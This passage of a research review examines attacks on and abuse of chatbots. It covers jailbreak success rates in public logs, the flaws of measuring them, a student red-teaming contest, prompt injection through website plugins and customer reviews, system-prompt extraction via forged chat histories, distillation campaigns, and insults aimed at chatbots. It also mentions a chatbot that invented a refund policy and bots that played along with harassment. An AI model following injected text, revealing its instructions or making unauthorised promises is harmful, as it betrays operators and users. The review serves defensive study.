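| GPT-4 | 368 | 109 | 30% | 34% |
| Claude 2 | 78 | 18 | 23% | 18% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 831 | 53 | 6% | 16% |

The gap between Vicuna-33B and Llama-2-13B-chat is too large to be an accident of measurement. Llama-2-13B-chat, which had safety training, clearly produced far less flagged text than Vicuna-33B, which had little. But the ratio of successes to attempts isn't the success rate of jailbreaks, because an "attempt" need not involve any trick. If a user asked Vicuna-33B for a sex scene in plain words and got one, the conversation counted as both an attempt and a success. A conversation can also count as a "success" without counting as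 an "attempt", if the model wrote something obscene in answer to an innocent message.

The models also faced different users. Vicuna-33B and Llama-2-13B-chat had about 30,000 conversations each, but the classifier flagged user messages in nearly 23% of Vicuna's conversations and under 3% of Llama's. People who wanted forbidden text may have stayed with the model that produced it, or a few of them may have submitted the same prompt many times, since the counts include duplicates. When the models are tested on the same 50 jailbreaks, the differences between them shrink, and GPT-3.5 does no worse than GPT-4.

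The classifier can miss successful jailbreaks and flag failed ones. Its categories in this study were sexual content, hate, harassment, self-harm and violence, so a jailbreak that produced working malware could count as a failure. This may partly explain DAN's low score in WildChat. The version that Shen and colleagues reproduce asks the chatbot to make predictions, present unverified information and pretend to have internet access, all of which it could do without triggering a flag. Conversely, a refusal that repeats the user's offensive words may count as a success.

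Shen and colleagues applied a stricter test in their own experiments, counting a jailbreak as successful only if the reply answered the forbidden question rather than giving general information about the topic. Prompts from their 11 largest clusters succeeded 68.5% of the time against GPT-3.5. The same questions succeeded 41.0% of the time without a jailbreak. OpenAI's November 2023 update then cut the success rate to below 10% for about 71% of the prompts, so a success rate from a log applies only to the model version running at the time.

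A jailbreak's measured success rate can depend heavily on the test used. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight kinds of attack on three models and judged the replies in three ways. Translating requests into languages with little training data appeared to succeed 96.0% of the time when they counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success. The rate fell to 2.7% when they used another language model to judge whether the reply was specific and convincing. They read 50 selected replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

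With a science-fiction frame, by contrast, a trained classifier found no successes, while the language-model judge found them in 37.3% of cases. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels for these replies, so they couldn't tell which judge was right. Still, fiction is one of the most popular techniques in real logs, and a classifier that misses harmful answers inside stories would understate how often it succeeds.

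Log studies usually report success per use or per conversation, which can be much lower than the share of users who eventually succeed after repeated attempts. If each try has a probability *p* of succeeding and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. At DAN's rate of 15.83% per use, a WildChat user who tried it four times would have had about a 50% chance of at least one flagged reply. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 in plain words, and none succeeded on the first try. When they sent each request 100 times, the language-model judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

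### Is there an arms race?

In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) argue that jailbreaks have not become more elaborate as companies have improved their defences. They combined six public datasets containing about 2.2 million conversations in total, including WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and two sets from hacking events at the DEF CON security conference, and sampled 103,981 conversations for detailed analysis. They measured the complexity of users' messages in many ways, such as length, variety of vocabulary, readability and how far a computer could compress the text.

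Jailbreaks and ordinary conversations were very similar. The researchers measured the differences with Cliff's delta, which pairs every jailbreak with every ordinary conversation, then subtracts the share of pairs in which the jailbreak scores lower from the share in which it scores higher. A delta of 0 means that neither kind tends to score higher, and 1 means that the jailbreak always does. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the difference was too small to matter by the researchers' standard. The largest difference was in length, with a delta of 0.20, which means that successful jailbreaks were longer than ordinary conversations in about 60% of pairs.

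The complexity of users' messages also stayed about the same over time, while the chatbots' replies became less toxic. Creo and colleagues conclude that human ingenuity limits how sophisticated jailbreaks become, and that talk of an escalating arms race is mistaken.

This conclusion depends on a very broad definition of a jailbreak. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as an attempt if an automatic tool gave the user's side a toxicity score above 0.5, and as a success if the reply was toxic too. They ignored intent because it is hard to measure. An insult that got a polite reply would thus count as a failed jailbreak, and a plain request for an obscene joke could count as a successful one. A disguised request for malware with no offensive words would be classed as an ordinary conversation. The most sophisticated attacks are therefore the most likely to be misclassified, which makes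 it harder to find a difference in complexity between jailbreaks and ordinary conversations.

The study mainly shows that toxic conversations are about as complex as other conversations. Shen and colleagues compared prompts that people had labelled as jailbreaks with ordinary posted prompts and found that the jailbreaks were 1.5 times as long on average. The jailbreaks also grew longer during 2023, peaking in June, September and November, when OpenAI released updates to ChatGPT. Attackers seem to have been responding to better defences, but the evidence is weak because it rests on three peaks in a single year and on texts that people chose to post.

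The copying in WildChat fits well with Creo and colleagues' narrower point that ordinary users seldom invent sophisticated attacks. But copying also weakens the idea of a natural limit, because a user who pastes in an expert's prompt needs none of the expert's skill. Creo and colleagues also warn that laypeople might adopt advanced attacks that researchers have published.

The evidence about change over time is also old and narrow. Only WildChat had suitable dates, and the version Creo and colleagues used ends in May 2024. Almost all of the fall in toxic replies happened in June 2023, when OpenAI updated its models, and the rate was roughly flat afterwards. A single drop is weak evidence that defences are steadily improving.

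Newer public logs don't fill the gap. WildChat-4.8M runs to July 2025, but according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a study of chatbots' response times, the public release leaves out conversations flagged as toxic. That removes most of the jailbreaks the usual methods could find. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* reports huge spikes in the later data, apparently from activity that wasn't real conversation, and excludes data from September 2024 onwards. Yan and colleagues studied publicly shared chats up to October 2025 and found toxic user messages in 6.8% to 9.7% of them, depending on the detector. But toxicity is a poor guide to jailbreaks, as in Creo and colleagues' study, and people choose which chats to share.

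The evidence of sophistication is clearer among experts. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Nineteen used ciphers to hide both the request and the answer, a far more technical method than asking for a persona. The researchers chose the 28 for variety, so the proportion doesn't show how often experts use ciphers, but the examples do show that people can devise more technical attacks than the plain-language ones by WildChat's users. It is unknown whether ordinary users have begun to copy such methods, because no open log from 2025 or 2026 both retains hostile conversations and covers a representative range of users.

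### What changes when the attackers are invited

Giarrusso and colleagues ran a contest at Sapienza University of Rome that shows how invited attackers differ from the users in a log. They gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English. The students worked on nine tasks, such as getting the model to express gender bias, give dangerous information or reveal a hidden word. They produced 1,364 dialogues and achieved their goal in 185 of them (13.6%).

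Impersonation and fiction appeared in 696 dialogues, or 51.0%. The next most common family of techniques, found in 624, set the model's goals against each other, for instance by telling it to disregard earlier instructions or never to refuse. Encodings and other disguises appeared in 139. These totals overlap because most dialogues used more than one technique. Personas and fiction are also common in the logs, which suggests that people turn to them readily whether or not anyone has asked them to attack.

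However, the students had very different aims from WildChat's users. None of the nine tasks asked for sexual content, which WildChat's seven leading prompts were mostly used to get. Three tasks had students attack the system prompt, which WildChat's users had little reason to do. The students also had a fixed time to fill and an incentive to experiment, whereas a WildChat user who found a working prompt could reuse it. The 51.0% is therefore a share of dialogues in which almost everyone was attacking, and it can't be used to estimate how common these techniques are among jailbreaks in ordinary use.

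Many users of LMSYS-Chat-1M came to test the models, so the dataset falls between a contest and a log of ordinary use. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports that these users tended to send adversarial and explicit prompts early on.

In a contest, researchers know what each attacker was trying to achieve, so they can judge success by the task instead of by a flag, and they can recognise an attack that unfolds slowly. Students who used no special technique succeeded in 7 of 110 dialogues (6.4%), while those who used only gradual escalation over several turns succeeded in 12 of 36 (33%). The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, so the true advantage could be much smaller. But gradual escalation was one of the two techniques with the most successes when used alone, and researchers who examine only single-turn conversations can't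 detect it.

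## Prompt injection and coordinated abuse of the service

Most of the leading jailbreaks in WildChat were attempts to get sexual content. People have other reasons to attack a company's own chatbot. Some of these attacks never appear in the users' messages, and others use messages that look ordinary.

### What a visitor gains by typing an injection

A visitor who gets a chatbot to repeat its system prompt learns what the operator has told it to do and refuse, and sometimes which tools it can use, such as an order lookup. This helps them plan another attack or copy a competitor's chatbot. In an example from Kaya and colleagues, a chatbot refuses to reveal its prompt, then reveals it after the attacker forges earlier messages in the conversation.

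Other visitors want free use of the model. The garden centre's chatbot may run on the same model as a paid assistant, so anyone who gets past the instruction to discuss only plants can have it write code at the garden centre's expense. When Kaya and colleagues checked 200 sites by hand, 13 of the chatbots had stopped working because the site had used up its OpenAI quota. There is no sign that injections caused this, but a site on a small budget would run out sooner if strangers used its chatbot for their own work.

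Some users try to get a promise or a discount from a chatbot. In *Real-world attacks on LLM applications*, an article for the security company Blue41, Vissers reports that in late 2023 customers manipulated a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot into offering cars for $1. Vissers also describes a user who got the delivery company DPD's chatbot to insult DPD, gaining only amusement and publicity. Both cases reached the press because they were funny and embarrassing, so they show that such attacks happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

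A chatbot can make an unauthorised promise without being attacked. Vissers contrasts cases of manipulation with Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy for bereaved travellers although no user had manipulated it. The airline had to honour the policy. A researcher who searched logs for unusual discounts and refunds would find both kinds of case, and would have to read the user's messages to tell them apart.

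Kaya and colleagues also tested how well injections work, using settings they had seen on real sites. Injections got the chatbot to do unauthorised tasks, such as coding, in 0 to 25% of cases when its software kept the operator's instructions separate from other text, and in 25 to 100% when it did not. A strictly worded system prompt could block attempts to give the chatbot unrelated work, but it did much less to protect the chatbot's tools. An attacker could still get the chatbot to run a tool with details the attacker had supplied. Injections are therefore likely to do more damage as companies let their chatbots look up orders, book appointments and send notifications.

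### How an injection arrives in other text

An indirect injection reaches the chatbot without the attacker opening the chat window. In the earlier spade review example, a program that collects text for the garden centre's chatbot copies the page, including the review, and stores it in pieces. Days later, a visitor asks which spade is best for clay. The software adds the stored pieces that best match the question to the model's input, and the model may follow the instruction in the review.

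The log may then show only an innocent question and what looks like an ordinary recommendation. Because the review stays in the chatbot's store, it can affect every later visitor who asks about spades. A study that mistook these victims for attackers could count dozens of attackers instead of one.

Files and emails can carry instructions in the same way. Vissers describes a Google Docs file that led Google's Bard chatbot to leak sensitive information, and a shared SharePoint file that took over Microsoft's Copilot. Both accounts come from security researchers, so they are better evidence that such attacks work than that criminals were using them.

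To detect an indirect injection, a researcher needs a copy of the retrieved text. A link to the page isn't enough, because the attacker or the shop may have since edited or deleted the review.

### What the chatbot plugins failed to separate

Kaya and colleagues studied plugins that let small businesses add a chatbot to their websites without building one. They searched the WordPress plugin marketplace for "ChatGPT Chatbot" and kept seven of the 116 results, after removing plugins that had few users, didn't work in their tests or couldn't use a site's own content. They found ten more plugins, which work on any website, through search engines and comparison articles. In August 2024, sites using these plugins made up about 0.027% of the domains in that month's snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They included the sites of local governments, universities and international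 airports, although the study left out the more expensive systems that large companies tend to buy.

The researchers then installed each plugin on a test site and watched what it sent to the model. Fifteen of the 17 plugins had tools that collected text from the website. None of these tools distinguished the owner's text, such as product descriptions, from text that customers had posted, such as reviews, and both went into the same data store.

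Most of the plugins also gave this text too much authority. Models learn in training to rank instructions by the label on each message, with "system" at the top and "tool" at the bottom. Text collected from a website should have the "tool" label, but only one of the 15 plugins used it. Seven labelled the text "system", which gave a customer's review the same standing as the owner's instructions, and the other seven labelled it as coming from the chatbot or the user.

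To see whether real shops were exposed, the researchers randomly picked 100 online shops that had a working chatbot built on the most popular plugin. Of these, 41 let customers post reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on product pages. The researchers asked each of the 36 chatbots about its shop's reviews, such as why a particular customer had complained about a product. Thirteen gave details that could only have come from the reviews, which is how the study arrived at its figure of about 13% of e-commerce sites.

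The 13% measures exposure, because the researchers planted nothing on real sites and reported no cases of anyone else doing so. With a sample of 100, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 8% to 21%, and other plugins could have different rates. The researchers think their figure is too low because they asked each chatbot at most five questions, some chatbots refused to discuss customers, and reviews are only one way outsiders' text gets onto a website.

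The study also found that most of these attacks would not show up in the site owners' logs. Only two of the 15 plugins showed the retrieved text in the owner's dashboard, and the rest recorded just the visitor's messages and the replies. The eight plugins that accepted forged chat histories did not show the forgeries either. With some plugins, the owner can still find the missing text in the model provider's records, but a researcher given only a dashboard export would not know to ask for it. After the researchers reported these problems, the developers of the most popular plugin fixed the forgery flaw. The second most popular remained vulnerable but began to log a warning when it detected a forgery.

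### Injections on the live web

Public web pages already contain prompt injections, though they are rare and mostly not aimed at shop chatbots. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They found 27,860 matches and confirmed that 12,075 were instructions to an AI system. The rest, more than half, were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Searching a chat log for the same phrases is likely to produce false alarms too, since people also ask chatbots about prompt injection.

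The confirmed injections were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. This is probably an undercount, since a search for known phrases misses injections that are worded differently.

Website owners had placed 80.6% of the injections. Another 17.6% were in material that others had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements, and only 1.8% were in users' comments and similar contributions. But an owner can add an instruction to every page of a site, whereas a comment usually affects one page. If we count websites instead, users were responsible for the injections on 81 of the 285 sites, or 28%.

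The researchers added 3,312 more injections from two search engines for internet-connected servers, then classified the aims of all 15,387. Some injections had more than one aim:

| Aim | Injections | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce rubbish | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Make AI systems reveal that they are not human | 3,096 | 245 |
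| Override instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract a system prompt or other secrets | 13 | 10 |

Many of these would count as attacks under the usual definition of indirect injection, but the people who wrote them might call them self-defence. The main targets were programs that collect web pages in bulk, and a site owner who tells such a program to print random numbers is trying to stop it from copying the site. The 13 attempts to extract secrets were the rarest kind but potentially among the most harmful, and their main targets were customer-service chatbots. Job applicants have also hidden instructions online to influence recruitment software, according to research by the security company Kaspersky, cited by Vissers.

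Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing injections. The models seldom followed the injected instructions. The highest rate was 8%, for smaller models that received a page as plain text, and it fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. This suggests a higher risk for the plugins in Kaya and colleagues' study, whose collection tools mostly discarded the structure and kept the visible text. But about 70% of the injections on the live web were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, which such tools would usually skip. An injection in a review that customers can read is more likely to reach the model.

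Neither study measures how often people try to inject instructions into a company's chatbot. Kaya and colleagues counted sites where an attack was possible, and Khodayari and colleagues counted pages that contained an attack, without knowing whether any chatbot had read them. The big research logs can't provide the rate either, because their chatbots had no operator's instructions. Measuring it would require operators' own logs, including the system prompts and retrieved text.

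Contests have produced far more examples. HackAPrompt, a public competition in 2023, collected about 600,000 prompts from people trying to make language models disobey their instructions. The collection is a useful record of the methods people tried on that year's models but, like other sets of invited attacks, it doesn't show how common such messages were on real websites.

### Networks of accounts

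A provider can detect some abuse only by comparing many accounts. Tamkin and colleagues used their tool for grouping similar conversations to find a network of automated accounts on the free version of Claude. The accounts were producing spam designed to rank highly in search results, and Anthropic banned them. A single request from such a network could look just like one from a small business that wants a web page about garden furniture. The provider can recognize the network because many supposedly separate customers are asking for much the same thing.

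Reselling access is another coordinated abuse. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, and *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that proxy services get round this by opening many fraudulent accounts and selling access to them. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. The service's customers might be asking for help with a spreadsheet, so someone reading the logs can't tell from a message's content how the sender got access.

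A study that classifies messages one at a time will miss both kinds of network. The public logs aren't much help either. WildChat's connection data can reveal a simple script, but the dataset has no payment details, and a proxy network can spread its traffic over many addresses.

### Copying a model's capabilities

The largest coordinated campaigns that Anthropic has reported were attempts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Distillation is often legitimate. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, as Google does for its Gemini Flash series, and that academics use distillation in research. Anthropic objects to companies secretly distilling Claude on a large scale without permission.

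In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It gave an example of the kind of prompt they used, which told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any analyst might write such a prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all drawing on the same narrow ability. In DeepSeek's case the accounts also shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests.

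Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them. The periods differ a good deal in length, so the last column gives a rough daily average:

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
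| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. In two days it could have produced more turns than the version of WildChat that Yan and colleagues describe contains. Counting distillation along with jailbreaks and abuse could therefore greatly change a provider's total of hostile turns, but it would change the number of hostile users much less.

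Some of the messages in these campaigns look suspicious on their own. The companies especially wanted the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers, which Anthropic tries to protect. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning, and another group asked Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into other languages. One company tried a different extraction technique in each of over 12,000 requests, then used the few techniques that worked in a larger campaign. A classifier can look for these attempts to trick Claude into bypassing a safeguard, but the ordinary coding and analysis requests contain far fewer signs of abuse.

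The counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and has argued that distillation strengthens the case for restricting exports of advanced chips. Outsiders can't inspect the traffic. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Google and OpenAI made similar accusations in February, which makes large-scale copying more believable but doesn't confirm Anthropic's numbers. The numbers also depend on the dates chosen. Lawfare gives an earlier figure for Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges from April 22 to June 5, a period that overlaps with the one in the September report, so the two totals can't be added. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) questions how much distillation contributes to the threat that policymakers fear.

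In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new safeguards had cut the data harvested by 90 to 99%. The figure, as quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), measures how much of Claude's reasoning distillers extracted, so attempts could be as frequent as before. Anthropic also can't count what it fails to detect, so a campaign that learned to avoid detection would look like an improvement.

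Safeguards affect what future logs will contain. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack, and that its classifier for extraction attempts blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Since late September, Anthropic has also charged for blocked requests, which makes repeated attempts more expensive. A drop in attempts after that date could mean that attackers had given up, moved to another company's model or found a method the classifier misses.

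Some of the traffic that Anthropic traced to Moonshot and DeepSeek came from people who did not know they were using Claude. Over ten days, Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to forward almost 300,000 requests from customers of its own Kimi model to Claude, and showed the customers Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The forwarded messages included internal company code and working passwords. Because an attacker controlled the accounts but ordinary customers wrote the messages, a study could reasonably count almost 300,000 hostile turns or none, depending on whether it classifies the account or the author. A study therefore needs to record account and author separately.

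## Insults, threats and sexual harassment aimed at the chatbot

Insults aimed at the chatbot are easy to recognise when reading a log but harder to count across a million conversations, because the usual tools mix them up with offensive text that users have asked the chatbot to write about someone else.

### Insulting the chatbot and asking it for insults

A moderation classifier flagged 21,167 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M for harassment, but its labels don't show whether the target was the chatbot, a private person or a whole group. Because the classifier checks only the content of messages, it may flag both a user who calls the chatbot a worthless idiot and one who asks it for a cruel joke about an ethnic group.

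In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He tried to separate the two kinds of message in that dataset's 777,453 English conversations. They compared the classifier's harassment and hate labels with their own search for phrases that people direct at a chatbot, including insults, threats, swearing and jailbreak wording. The classifier flagged 16,484 of about 1.5 million user turns and the search matched 31,755, but only 3,240 turns appeared in both.

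The researchers then had a language model judge samples of the flagged turns. The offensive content targeted the chatbot in 18 of the 223 sampled turns (8.1%) that the classifier had flagged but the search had missed, and in 35.0% of those that both had caught. Weighting these rates by the size of each group suggests that about 13% of all turns flagged for harassment or hate targeted the chatbot. Most of the others were requests for toxic text, such as racist jokes, or sexual stories and role-play full of swearing.

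The phrase search made different mistakes. Only 30% of its sampled insults and 11.5% of its sampled profanities were hostile to the chatbot. After allowing for both methods' errors, Zeng and colleagues estimate that users mistreated the chatbot in 0.90% of turns. That includes jailbreak phrases (about 0.35% of turns) and pressure for sexual content (0.32%), which leaves about 0.2% for insults, threats and everything else. The true figure could be much higher, because four of the 29 turns checked that neither method had flagged were missed cases.

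### Earlier chatbots and voice assistants

Researchers were studying abuse of chatbots long before ChatGPT. De Angeli and Carpenter, in *Stupid computer! Abuse and social identities* (2005), examined one day's log from Jabberwacky, an online chatbot built for entertainment. They took all 103 conversations with more than 20 user messages and a random selection of shorter ones, then dropped those mainly in languages other than English. Fourteen of the remaining 136 conversations were mostly about hard-core sex. Offensive terms made up about 10% of the words users typed most often, but this is a share of vocabulary and can't be compared with a rate per turn. Users often called Jabberwacky a liar when it contradicted itself, and stupid when they wanted to stress that it was a machine.

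Brahnam and De Angeli (2012) found in *Gender Affordances of Conversational Agents* that chatbots presented as female drew more sexual attention and swearing than those presented as male.

Cercas Curry and Rieser, in *#MeToo* (2018), studied sexual harassment of voice assistants. They had entered a chatbot in a competition for university teams, and they estimated with a keyword filter that users made sexually explicit remarks in about 4% of its 360,000 conversations. They condensed a sample of these remarks into 35 prompts and tried them on other systems, including Alexa and Siri. Because the researchers sent these prompts themselves, this second part is evidence only of how chatbots replied. The commercial assistants mostly avoided answering, for instance by showing search results. Chatbots that had learned from human conversations often replied incoherently, and sometimes seemed to flirt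 or replied with insults. Even a model the team had trained on text without profanities gave replies that read as flirting.

The most detailed of the older datasets is *ConvAbuse*. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021), in *ConvAbuse*, labelled 6,837 user messages from three very different systems:

| System | Purpose | Period | Messages | Ratings marked abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alana v2 | Social chat by voice, on Alexa | 2017 to 2018 | 2,652 | 27.2% |
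| CarbonBot | Selling carbon offsets, on Facebook Messenger | 2019 to 2020 | 1,515 | 6.7% |
| ELIZA | Imitating a psychotherapist, in text | 2002 to 2007 | 2,670 | 21.2% |

Only CarbonBot's figure is an estimate of how common abuse was, because the researchers labelled all of its messages. For the other two, they sampled conversations with different densities of offensive keywords to get enough abuse to study.

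Eight gender studies students labelled the messages, and at least three rated each one. They also saw the preceding exchange, since "are you sure you're not stupid?" can be an insult or a joke depending on what came before. They rated severity on a scale from 1 (not abusive) through 0 (unclear) to −3 (strongly abusive), and recorded whether the target was the system, another person or a group. They also assigned abusive messages one or more of eight types. Sexual harassment was the most common type, at about 40% of the abuse, followed by sexism (19%) and attacks on the system's intelligence (12%). Racism was rare and mostly aimed at other people.

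Users aimed 92% of their abuse at ELIZA, whereas about 13% of the harassment and hate flags in LMSYS-Chat-1M were for abuse aimed at the model. The two samples aren't strictly comparable, but much of the gap probably comes from differences in what the systems could do. Users had little reason to ask ELIZA for a racist story, because it couldn't write one. Language models can write almost anything, so offensive words in their logs are much more likely to be part of a request.

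### Abuse of today's chatbots

In November 2026 the press reported a study of 8 million messages sent to Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT between September 2025 and September 2026. According to 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026), a third of users regularly swore at the chatbots or insulted them. The headline of Cawley's *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (2026) makes the weaker claim that a third of US users had done this at least once.

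The weaker version is consistent with a low rate per conversation. If someone has 100 conversations a year and swears at the chatbot in one out of every 250, the chance of swearing at it at least once that year is 1 − (1 − 1/250)^100, or about 33%. A third of users could therefore have abused a chatbot even if almost all conversations were civil. Swearing is also a broader category than abuse, since it includes questions like "where the hell is my file?" that don't insult the chatbot.

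NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* (2026), which appears to describe the same study, reports that men used 33% more derogatory language than women and that chatbots were less likely to fix a problem when the complaint contained profanity. People are more likely to swear about problems the chatbot has already failed to solve, so swearing doesn't necessarily make the answers worse.

In the LMSYS-Chat-1M data, too, much of the abuse seems to come from frustration. Zeng and colleagues found that matches for jailbreak phrases and aggressive demands were most common in the first turn and fell by half in the second, which is consistent with people arriving with a prepared prompt. Matches for insults, threats and swearing became more common as conversations went on, rising from 0.53% of second turns to 1.25% of twelfth turns in conversations of at least twelve turns. Many of these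 matches are false alarms, so the trend is more informative than the rates.

Hostility of all kinds was also more common after the chatbot apologised, at 3.16% of the next turns compared with 1.66% otherwise. More than half of the apologies the researchers checked offered no solution, which may have annoyed people further. But a hard task can both lead the chatbot to apologise and make the user angry, and the researchers don't claim that apologies cause abuse.

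Evidence from companion apps is harder to interpret. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) used OpenAI's moderation tool to find the first extreme message in each dialogue between a user and a companion chatbot. Users started most of the harassment, sexual content and violence. The chatbots played along with about 45% of the harassment and 60 to 70% of the sexual and violent messages. But as in LMSYS-Chat-1M, the tool doesn't distinguish abuse from a threat in a story that the user and the chatbot are making up together, so anyone counting abuse has to read enough of the dialogue to find out which it is.

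### Abuse meant to corrupt a chatbot that learns

Some people abuse a chatbot to change how it treats everyone else. The best-known case is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within 24 hours it was posting offensive messages. PCWorld reports that Microsoft's Peter Lee blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" but took full responsibility for not foreseeing it.

Lee did not explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that users told Tay to repeat offensive phrases, and that Tay then added the phrases to its vocabulary. Repeating them would have been enough to embarrass Microsoft, since anyone could share a screenshot of the post. Adding them to its vocabulary would have been worse, because Tay might then have used them with people who had said nothing offensive.

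A complete log could show whether Tay was only repeating what users told it to say or had learned from them. If it was only repeating, each offensive post would directly follow an instruction to say it, whereas learned phrases would also turn up later in replies to innocent messages. A study that looked only for insults to the chatbot might miss the attack, because "repeat after me" is not an insult. The users who later received offensive replies to innocent messages can also look like participants in the attack, as can the victims of an indirect prompt injection.

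Jabberwacky was open to the same kind of attack because it built its replies from what earlier users had typed. It often claimed to be human because most of its users had. It mostly avoided obscenity because its developers had filtered out the great majority of abusive language.

Today's language models normally don't change from one conversation to the next, but a provider may use stored conversations to train a later version. Abuse could then affect the model months later, unless the provider filters it out. Zeng and colleagues suggest removing duplicates and screening the opening turns, where many prepared attacks appear. User ratings carry a similar risk. Cercas Curry and Rieser warn that a system trained to satisfy its customers could learn to agree with them even when they are abusive.

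### How chatbots and their providers respond

Amazon's early answer was a "disengagement mode" in which Alexa flatly refused to respond to sexually explicit questions, according to Quartz's *Apple and Amazon are under fire for Siri and Alexa's responses*.

Refusing in this way seems to do little to stop abuse. Li, Soylu and Manning (2021), in *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users*, tested several replies on real users of a social chatbot on Alexa. Over three months in 2020 they collected 13,276 conversations in which a user had said something offensive, and measured how many of those users did it again before the conversation ended:

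| Chatbot's reply | Conversations with another offence |
|---|---|
| Asks why the user said it | 95.2% |
| Politely declines to discuss it | 91.8% |
| Objects to the remark and changes the subject | 47.1% |
| Politely declines and changes the subject | 46.6% |
| Sympathises, declines and changes the subject | 43.2% |
| Politely declines, uses the user's name and changes the subject | 40.6% |

Changing the subject, for example by asking about the user's favourite musician, made by far the biggest difference. The effect of using the user's name is less certain, because the chatbot could do this only if the user had given one, and such users may have been more cooperative to begin with. The experiment also can't show whether anyone behaved better in their next conversation.

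Li and colleagues worried about their own results because most of the offensive remarks were sexual and Alexa has a female voice by default, so brushing the remarks aside could suggest that women tolerate harassment. But their figures also show that the chatbot could object openly with almost no drawback, as long as it then changed the subject.

Laboratory researchers have instead studied users' feelings. In *Empathy Is All You Need*, Chin, Molefi and Yi (2020) built on Chin and Yi's 2019 research into types of abuse and styles of reply. They assigned 98 people to insult, threaten or swear at three voice assistants, which responded with avoidance, empathy or a counterattack. People felt less angry and more guilty with the empathetic assistant. Because the researchers had asked them to be abusive, their guilt may differ from that of people who choose to be.

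Newer chatbots are hard to provoke. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), researchers had language-model chatbots talk to people who had posted toxic comments online. Some of these people tried to demean or manipulate the chatbots, but the chatbots never replied with anger in the 150 conversations the researchers analysed closely.

Some models can also end the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), the two models may do this in extreme cases, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks them to. They are not supposed to if someone may be in immediate danger. The user can't add to the ended conversation, but can start a new one at once or edit an earlier message and continue from there. A reporter tried to trigger the feature for The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, but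 Claude kept chatting.

The number of conversations that Claude ends would be a poor measure of abuse. Claude can also end a conversation over persistent requests for seriously harmful material, so the count would combine abuse with harmful requests, two categories that moderation classifiers also confuse. Users who edit a message and try again could also leave several versions of one conversation in the log.

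In October 2026 Anthropic prohibited repeated, needless abuse of its models. *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* (Kimmins, 2026) presented this as a ban on users. *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) reports that the rule doesn't mention bans and that ending the conversation remains the main form of enforcement. The rule doesn't cover ordinary frustration, criticism or legitimate testing. A user who calls Claude useless after a mistake therefore doesn't break it, though a phrase search would count the message as an insult.

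### Is abuse an attack?

The oldest argument for taking abuse seriously is that users' behaviour towards machines can carry over to people. Cercas Curry and Rieser made this argument, though they did not think the systems' own well-being was at stake. They cited research on violent video games and reports of children learning bad manners from voice assistants. This is fairly weak support, since video games are not chatbots and the reports about children are anecdotes.

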